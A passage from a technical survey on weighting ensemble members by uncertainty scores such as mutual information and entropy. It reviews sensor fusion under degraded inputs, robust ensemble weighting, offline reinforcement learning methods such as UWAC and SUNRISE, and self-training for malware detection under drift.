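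MI weights are not estimated from past errors, but they are noisy too. Each MI comes from a limited number of passes, someone has to choose λ, and the link between MI and error may change as the inputs drift. Zhou and Lin met a similar problem with inverse-variance weights fitted on the original data, which gave about 50% higher squared error than equal weights on a shifted housing dataset. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) argues that weights should account for uncertainty in measured performance, and finds in simulations that doing so favours combining several sources when samples are small.

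A cautious designer can stay closer to equal weights by choosing a small λ or by averaging the computed weights with equal ones. Similarly, Zhou and Lin fit separate weights for each region of the input space, then mix them with the overall weights. A region's own weights get a share of n/(n + 10), where n is the number of labelled examples in the region, so the two sets count equally when n is 10.

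### Entropy and variance weights in a product of experts

Ong and colleagues compare three weighting schemes for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a variance, starting from a prior variance that falls near its training data. Fitting one to n examples takes time proportional to n³, so they divide the data among many small models, called experts, with about 200 examples each. The combined prediction is the product of the experts' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight wₘ. Its mean is

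μ = Σ (wₘ/σₘ²) μₘ / Σ (wₘ/σₘ²),

where μₘ and σₘ² are the mean and variance from expert m. The weights come from how much the training data have reduced an expert's uncertainty at the new input:

- Entropy weights are proportional to ½ ln(prior variance / σₘ²).
- Variance weights are proportional to the prior variance minus σₘ².
- Uniform weights are the same for every expert.

The uniform scheme weights experts by inverse variance, unlike the plain average from the forecasting literature, because the formula for the mean already divides by σₘ² when all wₘ are equal. The other two schemes favour confident experts even more. If two experts have a prior variance of 1 and remaining variances of 0.1 and 0.5, the first expert's share of the combined mean is 83% with uniform weights, 90% with variance weights and 94% with entropy weights.

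Ong and colleagues tested the schemes on four synthetic functions and six real datasets, using half of each for training and half for testing. The table shows the average root mean squared error before they applied their correction to the variances.

| How the experts divide the data | Entropy | Variance | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested groups of nearby points | 0.446 | 0.459 | 0.495 |
| k-means clusters | 0.461 | 0.471 | 0.541 |
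| At random | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.473 |

Entropy weights were slightly more accurate, while variance weights gave slightly better calibrated uncertainty. When the prior variances are equal, entropy weights penalise uncertain experts more strongly, as the two-expert example shows, although Ong and colleagues suggest that variance weights do. Variance weights also depend on the size of each expert's prior variance, whereas entropy weights depend only on the proportion of it that remains, so putting the experts on a common scale matters here too.

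How the data was divided among the experts mattered more than the choice between entropy and variance. If each expert is trained on a group of nearby points, the experts are good in different regions, so the weights can favour whichever expert was trained on the region of the new input. With a random division, all the experts are trained on the same kind of data and are about equally good everywhere, so the three schemes perform almost equally well.

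## Weighted combinations tested on degraded and shifted inputs

Giving uncertain predictors less weight (Premise 5) is most likely to help when two predictors use different sensors and only one sensor fails, because the other predictor can then take over. Tian and colleagues tested UNO in this situation, and they tried mutual information (MI) from dropout passes as one of the scores for setting the weights.

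### Colour and depth networks in UNO

Tian and colleagues trained two networks to label every pixel of simulated scenes. One network received the colour image and the other a depth image, which records how far away each point is. The training images showed clear weather and moderate fog. The researchers tested the networks on those two conditions and ten new ones, including heavy fog, snow, motion blur and several kinds of pixel noise. Each new condition damaged only the colour image or only the depth image.

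UNO processes a test image in four steps:

1. Compute an uncertainty score at every pixel for each network, and average it over the image.
2. Convert each average into a deviation ratio δ, which compares it with the network's usual level on the training images.
3. Flatten the network's prediction by multiplying its raw scores by δ.
4. Merge the two predictions with a rule called noisy-or.

The deviation ratio is

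δ = μ_train / (μ_train + max(0, μ_test − μ_train − σ_train)),

where μ_train and σ_train are the mean and standard deviation of the score on the training images and μ_test is its average on the new image. Suppose a network's MI has a mean of 0.02 in training and a standard deviation of 0.01. An image with an MI of 0.03 gets a ratio of 1, and an image with an MI of 0.13 gets 0.02/0.12 = 0.17. The ratio never exceeds 1, so a network gains nothing from unusually low uncertainty.

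Noisy-or gives class c the score 1 − Π(1 − pₖ(c)), where the product is over the networks, then rescales the scores to sum to one. For two networks with probabilities p and q, the score before rescaling is p + q − pq. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.91, while two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.75. Because one confident network can produce a higher score than two moderately confident ones, the rule should be combined with some way to limit the influence of a network that is confidently wrong.

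Suppose the depth network gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first class is correct. Motion blur causes the colour network to return 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Unweighted noisy-or gives 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08, so the combined prediction is the second class, which is wrong. A ratio of 0.13 for the colour network flattens its prediction to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29. The combination then becomes 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, with the correct class ranked first.

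The results below are mean intersection-over-union, averaged over classes. For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labelling assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A perfect labelling scores 100. "Single-pass entropy" is the entropy of the prediction from one run with dropout off.

| Score that sets δ | Clear weather | Average over 12 conditions |
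|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted noisy-or) | 82.56 | 71.76 |
| MI | 80.81 | 75.06 |
| Total entropy | 80.80 | 75.46 |
| Single-pass entropy | 82.62 | 76.89 |
| Temperature | 80.75 | 74.45 |
| Lowest δ from temperature, total entropy and MI | 80.77 | 76.95 |
| Lowest δ from temperature and single-pass entropy | 82.62 | 78.36 |

The temperature comes from a small extra network that outputs a multiplier for the raw scores at each pixel. Tian and colleagues trained it to minimise log loss on the training images, and it learned to make predictions less confident in foggy areas. They chose the combination in the last row as the final version of UNO, so UNO in its final form uses no dropout score. (The published scores for unweighted noisy-or average 71.53 rather than 71.76, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

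All the weighted versions beat unweighted noisy-or on average, which supports Premise 5. The MI version averages 1.83 points below single-pass entropy over the twelve conditions, but most of that gap probably comes from the networks that made the predictions, not from the weights. In clear weather, every deviation ratio averages 1.00, so the weights should have almost no effect, yet the MI version is already 1.81 points behind. Total entropy is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of dropout passes as MI, and it leads MI by only 0.4 points. Tian and colleagues give one score per condition and no margin of error, so a gap that small could be chance.

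UNO was also compared with networks that learn to merge colour and depth internally. One of these, SSMA, scored 87.35 in clear weather, above UNO's 82.62. But it had learned to rely on both images, and when the colour image was blacked out, its score fell to 33.02, while UNO scored 79.72. Over all twelve conditions, SSMA averaged 62.49. Adding it to UNO as a third predictor raised UNO's average to 80.00.

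### What MI missed

The average deviation ratios show which kinds of damage each score detected. A ratio of 1.00 means no reaction.

| Damage | MI | Total entropy | Single-pass entropy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: heavy fog | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Colour: motion blur | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Colour: brightness | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Colour: blackout | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
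| Colour: impulse noise | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Depth: Gaussian noise | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Depth: shot noise | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Depth: impulse noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

MI reacted more strongly than either entropy to fog, blur and brightness, but hardly at all to blackout and not at all to impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. A stronger reaction did not always help. Under motion blur, MI flattened the colour network's prediction far more than total entropy did, but the combination scored lower with MI (78.28) than with total entropy (79.68). Heavy flattening probably discards useful information that a blurred image still contains.

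Impulse noise on the colour image is the more serious failure. Total entropy rose a lot, as its ratio of 0.35 shows, while MI stayed near its usual level. Nearly all of the increase was therefore in expected entropy, the part counted as noise. The passes gave similarly uncertain predictions for the labels, so subtracting expected entropy removed the increase that would have signalled the problem.

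That reading may be correct, since the image was noisy. But the usual reason for ignoring noise when weighting predictors is that it affects them all equally, which is true only if they receive the same input. Here the noise affected only the colour network, so that network's expected entropy was a good reason to trust the depth network more. For predictors with separate sensors, total entropy may well be a better basis for weights than MI, even if the split works perfectly.

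Neither entropy responded to impulse noise in the depth image either. In this condition, unweighted noisy-or scored 47.47 and UNO scored 64.80, a gain that came from the temperature. Tian and colleagues take the lowest ratio from several scores because one score can detect degradation that the others miss. The drawback is that a false alarm from any one score flattens a good prediction.

### Uncertainty retrained on distorted images

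Predictors that all start from the same image can also have different weaknesses. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained one network on ordinary colour photographs and seven others on processed versions of them, such as edges, a greyscale copy or a copy with fine detail removed. A change in brightness barely affects the edges, and removing fine detail also removes much of the pixel noise. The networks predicted depth, surface orientation, or how a scene would look under different lighting.

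For each pixel, each network predicts a value and the scale b of a Laplace distribution for its error. A Laplace distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. Its variance is 2b², so inverse-variance weights are proportional to 1/b². Three networks with scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 get weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The forecasting literature uses the same weighting, but with a known variance instead of a learned one.

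The weights are a form of entropy weighting and don't measure disagreement between passes. A Laplace distribution with scale b has entropy 1 + ln(2b), so the exponential rule with λ = 2 gives weights proportional to 1/b². A separate comparison with single-pass entropy under that rule would have been redundant.

At first, the learned scale b did not rise enough to match the growing error as distortion increased. Yeo and colleagues therefore trained the networks further on images with Gaussian noise and blur, to make b match the actual error while keeping the predicted values almost unchanged. They then tested the networks on 11 other distortions, each at five intensities. The retrained scale followed the error much more closely on these unseen distortions.

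An ordinary deep ensemble did not do this. On the lighting task, the spread of its predictions rose with the error until it reached about 0.15, then stopped rising while the error kept growing. A weight based on this spread would have been about the same for bad and very bad predictions.

With the retrained scales, inverse-variance weights gave clearly lower errors than equal weights on the unseen distortions. They did at least as well as an extra network that learned to merge the predictions. The advantage grew with the number of networks. Inverse-variance weights also beat equal weights under deliberate attacks on the images. For the strongest attack on the lighting task, their error was 22.0, compared with 35.0 for a deep ensemble and 34.4 for a single network.

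Variety among the predictors helped even when they were weighted equally, and the eight networks often beat a deep ensemble whose members all saw the original image. The varied networks still did better when Yeo and colleagues gave the deep ensemble retrained scales and inverse-variance weights. In classifying distorted ImageNet photographs, an equal average of the eight networks' probabilities had an error of 67.85, compared with 70.43 for a deep ensemble of the same size and 76.21 for a single network. These errors are scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The deep ensemble was very slightly better on undistorted photographs.

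### Scores in newer systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 weight models by uncertainty scores other than MI. One of them, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026), uses federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client runs MC dropout on its own validation examples and computes the average total entropy. The server gives clients with lower entropy more influence on the shared model. The system could compute MI from the same dropout passes.

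This choice may favour clients whose cases are easier. If two clients have learned equally much but half the recordings at one are ambiguous, that client will have higher total entropy and lose influence, although its model is no worse. MI is meant to exclude this kind of ambiguity, so it might suit this system better than it suited UNO. The weights also come from one average per client, so they can't respond to an individual input.

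*Federated Inference* (2026) sets weights for each input by applying the exponential rule to the entropy of each model's prediction, with a constant β in the role of λ. *BPE* (2026) also computes weights from entropy, but it first compares each model's entropy with a stored profile of that model, much as UNO does. It subtracts the profile's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so unlike UNO, it also gives a model more weight for being more certain than usual.

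*Who to Trust?* (2025) addresses federated learning in which clients share predictions instead of model weights. The proposed method uses the density of the predictions' raw scores to reduce the influence of unreliable predictions.

One system has "mutual information" in its name but uses the quantity for something else. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MIDAS*, estimate sentiment from text, audio and video when parts of the data are missing. They use mutual information during training to separate what the three sources share from what is specific to each. The weights come from the variance of the distributions that represent each source. The system converts each variance into an entropy u and computes

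w = 1 / (1 + exp(10(u − ū))),

where ū is the average over the six representations, two per source. A representation with an entropy 0.1 above average gets a weight of 0.27, and one with an entropy 0.1 below average gets 0.73.

The system applies these weights in an attention layer, which scores each representation and turns the scores into shares with a softmax. A low w moves the score towards zero, which reduces the representation's share if its score was positive but increases it if the score was negative. This is a possible flaw, because an uncertain source can gain influence.

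MIDAS did slightly better than ten earlier systems on most measures in tests that removed up to 90% of the data. On the larger of two English datasets, its accuracy at telling negative from positive clips was 78.4%, against 77.8% for the next best system. These tests compared whole systems, so they can't show how much the weights contributed.

### When weights should depend on the input

Weights that change with the input can perform worse than fixed ones even when the predictors differ a lot. Zhou and Lin studied when changing the weights helps, using 12 regression tasks in which the data shifted between training and use. In one task, models trained on white wines were used to predict ratings of red wines. In another, models trained on house prices in southern California were used to predict prices in northern California. Each task had five models of different types, including a random forest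 and a small neural network, and 512 labelled examples from the new conditions.

They divided the inputs into eight regions and compared one set of weights for all regions with a separate set for each. They chose all the weights from errors on labelled examples, without using an uncertainty score. They then used 205 of those examples to estimate how much the separate weights would help, always testing on examples left out of the fit. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain on test data, which fell to 0.83 when they added four more tasks.

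Disagreement between the five models was almost useless for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.02. The size of the shift was more useful, with a correlation of 0.66. Neither correlation tests MI directly, because both compare whole datasets, while MI measures disagreement within one predictor and sets weights input by input. Still, they weaken the argument that a pool with a lot of disagreement must need flexible weights.

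To show what flexible weights need, Zhou and Lin added artificial errors to the predictions from a bicycle rental task, controlling which models were left unaffected. The gains below are reductions in squared error, with the target scaled to a variance of 1.

| Direction of the added errors | Which model escapes | Gain over fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | None | 0.0000 |
| Same everywhere | The same one everywhere | 0.0007 |
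| Varies by region | None | 0.0000 |
| Varies by region | A different one in each region | 0.0910 |

No weights can help much if every model fails together, and fixed weights can favour a model that is always the best. When the alternative is a good set of fixed weights, Premise 5 must therefore require both that some predictor does better on the affected inputs and that the better predictor changes from input to input. UNO's tests met this condition by damaging the colour image in some cases and the depth image in others.

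When Zhou and Lin made the original predictions more varied, the lowest possible error fell by 0.058 with fixed weights but only by 0.022 with regional ones, so regional weights had less room to improve on fixed ones.

Learning the regional pattern from labels also takes many examples. In the artificial experiment, the realised gain was 0.005 with 64 labelled examples, became substantial only at about 256, and reached 0.098 with 1,024. Uncertainty scores avoid the need for these labels, provided that they still rank the predictors correctly after the shift.

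On the California data, inverse-variance weights gave about 50% more squared error than equal weights. Zhou and Lin had fitted the variance estimates for these weights to held-out data from the south. For normal distributions too, inverse-variance weights are the exponential rule applied to entropy with λ = 2, so essentially the same rule failed here and succeeded for Yeo and colleagues. One plausible reason is that Yeo and colleagues had retrained their uncertainty estimates on distorted images, while the California estimates came only from familiar data.

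Zhou and Lin's procedure replaces fixed weights only after a test on labelled examples. In 36 runs on the original tasks, it switched 22 times, but 11 of those switches were to a combination that doesn't depend on the input and mainly corrects the overall level and scale. In 12 further runs on four new tasks, it switched twice, reducing squared error by 11% and 16%. Of the 72 possible replacements in those 12 runs, 40 would have increased the error, one of them by a factor of 30.

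### Fixed weights chosen to withstand label shift

Fixed weights can also prepare for a shift in advance. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose them so that performance degrades slowly as the class frequencies change. They measure loss with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For a set of weights w and class frequencies q, they look for the smallest κ that satisfies

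loss(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · KL(q ‖ q_ref) for every possible q,

where q_ref is the original set of frequencies and τ is a target for the loss under them. They call κ the fragility and choose the weights that minimise it.

Suppose five classes are initially equally common, τ is 0.5 and κ is 0.2. If every example then comes from one class, the KL divergence is ln 5 = 1.609, and the loss can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.82. A higher τ allows a higher loss under the original class frequencies in return for more stability. In a test on film reviews, raising τ improved accuracy under severe shift up to about 0.9, but lowered it when there was no shift.

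The method uses labelled training data and no uncertainty score. Cetinkaya and colleagues compared it with equal weights, but not with weights based on entropy or MI. They combined eight language models to grade film reviews from 1 to 5 (SST-5) and sort questions into six types (TREC). In the most severe test, every example came from the class the models found hardest.

| How the weights were chosen | SST-5 accuracy | TREC accuracy |
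|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Lowest average loss in training | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Lowest loss on the worst group | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Lowest fragility | 36.3% | 72.0% |

Equal weights did badly in this test, although they are hard to beat in forecasting. The test suits the new method, which is designed for shifts towards the hardest classes. Weights based on MI would not account for such a shift, because a model that confuses the hardest class with another would keep the same weight on those inputs however common they became.

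The gains were smaller under natural shifts. On news headlines, with training data from 2012 to 2015 and test data from 2016 to 2018, the lowest-fragility weights reached 78.8% accuracy, the next best combination 78.4%, and the best single model 78.2%. On toxicity detection in online comments, the lowest-fragility weights reached 72.1%, the best single model 71.6%, and the next best combination 70.6%.

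## Weighting in systems that learn from their own predictions

In the combinations tested so far, a wrong prediction affects only one answer. When a system also trains on its own predictions, one error can cause errors on other inputs, which researchers call error propagation. This can happen when an agent learns the long-term value of its actions, when a classifier labels its own training data, and when a language model learns from a reward model. Giving uncertain predictions less weight might keep such errors from spreading.

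Values and rewards are numbers, so methods that estimate them measure disagreement by variance or standard deviation. Mutual information (MI) appears only in classifiers that label their own data, and many of those use simpler scores instead.

### How one wrong value spreads

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. It learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The training target for Q(s, a) is

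r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The target therefore contains another of the network's own predictions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new.

In a small example with γ = 0.9, an agent moves through three states, A, B and C. At A, it can stop for a reward of 2 or go forward to B for no reward. At B, it can go forward to C, also for no reward, and at C it can finish for a reward of 1. The dataset contains all of these moves. The agent could also jump at C for no reward, but the dataset has no example of this, and the network happens to predict a value of 10 for it.

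1. The target for going forward at B becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. It should be 0.9.
2. The target for going forward at A becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It should be 0.81.
3. At A, the agent compares 8.1 with 2 for stopping. It goes forward, jumps at C and gets nothing.

The agent makes a bad choice two steps before the unfamiliar action, even though every example in the dataset is accurate. An agent that could keep experimenting would soon try the jump and correct its estimate of the jump's value.

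Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that taking the maximum makes such errors more likely, because it favours values that are too high. If ten actions are all worth 1 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 2.54.

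The error can also grow. Suppose the network's shared weights keep the value of jumping at 1.2 times the value of going forward at B. Each round of training then multiplies both values by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 30 rounds they are about ten times as high.

### Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to break this loop with dropout. Their method, UWAC, adds weights to BEAR, an earlier offline algorithm that keeps the agent's choices close to the actions in the dataset. BEAR trains a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. UWAC changes the training as follows:

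1. Take an example from the dataset and let the actor propose actions for the next state.
2. Run the critic 100 times with dropout on, and compute the variance of the next state's value.
3. Multiply the critic's squared error by β/variance, where β is a constant.
4. Weight the actor's objective in the same way, using the variance of the value it is trying to raise.

This is the epistemic part of the variance split, since Wu and colleagues leave out the noise term. They also cap the inverse variance at 1.5, so that a very small variance can't produce a very large weight.

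In the three-state example, suppose the passes have a variance of 25 for jumping at C and 0.04 for finishing. With β = 0.8, the weights are 0.032 and 1.2. If the actor proposes each action half the time, the targets at B are 9 and 0.9, and an unweighted critic would settle at their average, 4.95. With the weights, it settles at 1.11, close to the correct 0.9.

However, a weight changes only how strongly an example affects the critic and leaves the example's target unchanged. If the actor always proposed the jump, every target at B would be 9, and the critic would still learn that value, but more slowly.

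Wu and colleagues tested UWAC on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows their results averaged over three simulated walking robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. CQL is a rival method that directly lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

| Source of the data | UWAC | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 17.5 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
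| Half-trained agent | 64.3 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Everything the half-trained agent met in training | 37.7 | 30.5 | 40.5 |
| Half-trained agent and expert, mixed | 120.6 | 63.3 | 90.7 |
| Expert | 128.2 | 108.2 | 122.9 |
| Average | 73.7 | 53.5 | 66.5 |

UWAC also did better than BEAR on a simulated hand with 24 joints. Trained on a few human demonstrations of twirling a pen, UWAC scored 65.0 and BEAR scored −1.0. BEAR often improved early and then collapsed. The collapses began within five epochs of its predicted values rising far above the rewards it earned, while UWAC's predicted values stayed realistic. Other methods scored higher than UWAC on four of the twelve hand tasks.

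UWAC did less well in a later comparison by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), who retrained the methods on a newer release of the walking datasets for *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. UWAC averaged 50.4, BEAR 38.8 and CQL 67.4. UWAC had been 7 points above CQL in the earlier comparison and was now 17 below. It was still well ahead of BEAR, but much of that lead came from a few tasks, including one where UWAC scored 75.4 and BEAR about zero.

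### What the ablations credit to the weights

On the hand tasks, UWAC adds not only weights to BEAR but also dropout in the critic and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the critic's output can change. Wu and colleagues trained a version with both of these additions but no weights. It did worse than UWAC and even worse than plain BEAR, so the gain comes from the weights. Spectral normalisation by itself kept the values stable but gave poor results, which suggests that stable values are not enough.

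The source of the variance mattered less. UWAC still beat BEAR when ensembles replaced dropout, and one type of ensemble performed almost the same as dropout. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance made no noticeable difference.

Weights below one also slow down training, but this seems unlikely to explain the improvement, because BEAR's values exploded at all three learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried, from 0.001 down to 0.00001.

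It is less clear that the weights work by detecting unfamiliar actions. The variance does distinguish them to some extent. On expert data for one walking robot, it separated recorded actions from random ones with a score of 0.845, where 0.5 is chance. But in the one-weight dropout example, the standard deviation across passes was proportional to the prediction. If UWAC's critic behaves similarly, exploding values would raise its variance and lower the weights even for familiar actions, which by itself would slow the explosion.

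Wu and colleagues also give a convergence proof, in which a small β limits the error. The argument fails because they normalise the weights, so β cancels. The proof also assumes that predictions equal their targets on average, which rules out errors that all passes share.

Bai and colleagues' own method, PBRL, changes the targets instead of the weights. It trains several critics and uses the standard deviation of their value estimates as the uncertainty. It also adds training examples that pair states from the dataset with actions chosen by the current actor. The target for each of these actions is its current value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the three-state example, if the critics' standard deviation for jumping is 5 and the multiple is 1, the target is 5 instead of 10, and the value of jumping starts to fall.

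PBRL averaged 74.4 in the comparison where UWAC scored 50.4. PBRL also subtracts a penalty from the ordinary targets, but this can't explain much of the gain, because the best multiplier for the penalty was at most 0.01. With that multiplier, a standard deviation of 5 would lower a target by no more than 0.05. Bai and colleagues found that the added examples were essential. These examples correct the unfamiliar value directly, whereas UWAC can only limit how much it affects the training of other values.

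### SUNRISE and the null result

Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, used a milder weight for online learning, where the agent keeps collecting data. SUNRISE trains five agents, each with its own actor and critic, on random subsets of shared experience. The weight on an example is

w = 0.5 + 1/(1 + exp(T·s)),

where s is the standard deviation of the five critics' values for the next state and action, and T is a constant. If T = 10, a standard deviation of 0 gives a weight of 1, 0.1 gives 0.77, and 1 or more gives almost exactly 0.5. No example ever loses more than half its weight. In the three-state example, weights of 1 and 0.5 would lower the value at B only from 4.95 to 3.6.

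SUNRISE uses disagreement in the opposite way to choose actions. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each action's value, which encourages the agents to try uncertain actions. The agents seek out unfamiliar situations but give less weight to predictions about them when learning.

The table compares SUNRISE with SAC, the single-agent algorithm it builds on, after 200,000 steps. Scores are average rewards over ten runs.

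| Simulated robot | SAC | SUNRISE |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4,474 | 4,502 |
| Walker | 300 | 1,237 |
| Hopper | 1,781 | 2,643 |
| Ant | 980 | 1,502 |
| Slim humanoid | 1,372 | 1,927 |

SUNRISE beat the algorithm it extended on 23 of 26 Atari games. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights, because SUNRISE also adds the ensemble and the new exploration rule. Lee and colleagues tested the weights separately by adding random noise to the rewards during training. SUNRISE learned faster and reached higher scores with the weights than without them. On the slim humanoid with stronger noise, it also did better with these weights than with random ones between 0.5 and 1. This is good evidence that basing the weights on disagreement helps, at least when rewards are noisy.

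Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, found no such benefit. Their method, ED2, also trains five actors and critics. Adding SUNRISE's weights to it did not improve performance on four simulated robots. ED2 performed worse when they used the weights in place of clipped double Q-learning, in which each target uses the lower of two critics' values.

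They also rebuilt SUNRISE on SOP, the single-agent algorithm underlying ED2. The rebuilt version beat plain SOP on only two of twelve tasks, and on the standard ant task it scored 771 to plain SOP's 5,507. The exploration rule also changed, so this comparison is weak evidence about the weights, and the direct test on ED2 is more informative.

Both studies may be right. Lee and colleagues tested the weights on their own only with noisy rewards, while ED2's tests had no added noise. ED2 also lowers its targets through clipped double Q-learning, which may leave fewer inflated values for the weights to suppress. Its critics all train on the same batches, so they may disagree less than SUNRISE's. ED2 also uses the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels any change that scales all the weights equally. The weights can then matter mainly through their differences between examples, which SUNRISE limits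 to a factor of two.

### Weighting by the target or by the prediction

*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) builds on SUNRISE to control physical systems, such as a particle drifting in a swirling current, but it doesn't settle this dispute. Botteghi and colleagues train the agents in noise-free simulations, then test them with noisy measurements and wrong physical parameters. They report more stable training and greater robustness than with existing methods. However, HypEMBER also uses extra networks to adapt the agents to each system's physical parameters, so this comparison can't isolate the weights' effect.

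*Puzzle it Out* (2026) weights data generated by a learned model of the environment. A generated example's chance of being used in training is inversely proportional to its uncertainty, while all real examples have the same chance. This seems sensible, because generated examples can be wrong in ways that real ones cannot.

Other methods differ in which uncertainty they use. UWAC and SUNRISE measure disagreement about the next state, whose value is used to compute the target. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the variance across critics for the current state and action, whose value is being updated. In the three-state example, the bad target at B comes from the jump at C. If the critics disagree about the jump but agree about going forward at B, only a weight based on uncertainty in the target will reduce the bad target's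 influence.

Gao and colleagues also use the current prediction. Their weight is the average standard deviation divided by the example's own, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, an example with twice the average uncertainty gets half the weight, and changing the units of reward makes almost no difference. The standard deviation comes from a single critic that predicts the spread of possible returns, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty as well.

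The method combines the weights with lower targets, subtracting a random multiple of the standard deviation from each value. The combination matched or beat leading methods on eight control tasks. As with the comparison in HypEMBER, this result can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the other changes.

Gao and colleagues warn that too much pessimism stops an agent from trying good but unfamiliar actions, but their example doesn't show this. In the example, two actions have true values of 1 and 2, the critic overestimates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. They conclude that the agent will prefer the worse action, but the penalised values are 1.0 and 1.6, so it still chooses the better one. The second penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the choice.

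In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) train more often on examples with high epistemic uncertainty instead of down-weighting them. Their method beat several established ones on Atari games. This need not conflict with UWAC, because an uncertain target is a reason for caution, but an uncertain prediction is a good opportunity to learn if its target is reliable. A weight that falls as the current prediction becomes more uncertain therefore risks slowing learning where the agent has most to learn.

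### Training on a model's own labels

In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then retrains on its own labels, called pseudo-labels. This is attractive under drift because true labels are slow and expensive to obtain. In malware detection, an analyst can review only about 80 files a day, according to *CITADEL* (2025).

Wrong pseudo-labels tend to reinforce themselves. Suppose the four passes from the earlier example (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with an MI of 0.035) favour the wrong class. Using their prediction as a training label sets the target probability for that class to 1. After retraining, every pass might return 0.98, which would make the MI zero. The wrong prediction would then appear to be among the most reliable in the next round.

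DroidEvolver, an early system for detecting Android malware, used the combined prediction of five models as the label and retrained any model that diverged from the others. This retraining removes disagreement whether or not the majority is right. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that a later study with a realistic share of malware found a sudden and severe drop in DroidEvolver's performance.

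Two methods from outside malware detection use dropout to limit the damage. In *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) sample texts in proportion either to 1 − MI, which favours texts on which the passes agree, or to MI, which favours difficult ones. They then weight each selected text's loss by the logarithm of one over the text's variance. With 20 to 30 labelled texts per class, the method averaged 91% accuracy on five datasets, within three points of models trained on thousands of labels.

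*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) uses a hard cut-off and does not use MI. It keeps a label only if its probability is high and the standard deviation of that probability across dropout passes is low. The probabilities from the four passes above have a standard deviation of 0.11, so a limit of 0.05 would exclude that label.

Recent malware systems mostly select pseudo-labels by the confidence of a single prediction. CITADEL uses a high confidence threshold, and analysts label some of the other files. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses no human labels for new files. It trains on labelled and unlabelled files together, then assigns pseudo-labels and discards those that look unreliable.

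Evidence on MI itself comes from a system that rejects uncertain predictions but does not retrain on them. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), a classifier mislabeled 1.16% of 310,000 Windows files. The table shows what remained after rejection. "Knowledge uncertainty" is a common name for MI.

| Score used for rejection | Share of files accepted | Errors among accepted files |
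|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 84.4% | 0.22% |
| Expected entropy | 85.7% | 0.23% |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 88.2% | 0.27% |

Filtering by any of the three scores would remove most wrong labels before retraining. These figures are not enough to rank the scores, because a filter that accepts more files will usually accept more wrong labels too.

However, if a model trains only on its most certain predictions, it mostly sees familiar files, which are the safest to label but from which it learns least about drift. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the two classes differently. New malware often looks harmless, so a prediction of "harmless" needs high confidence. False alarms are rare, so even a low-confidence prediction of "malware" is usually right. MORPH samples malware predictions at random above a low threshold, deliberately including uncertain ones. Down-weighting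 these files by uncertainty would discard much of what the model could learn from them.

ADAPT adjusts a separate threshold for each of the two classes as confidence changes. If the malware threshold is 0.9 and the average confidence of the month's malware predictions is 0.7, weighting these values equally gives a new threshold of 0.8. ADAPT also trains on altered and blended copies of its examples, which makes its confidence more accurate.

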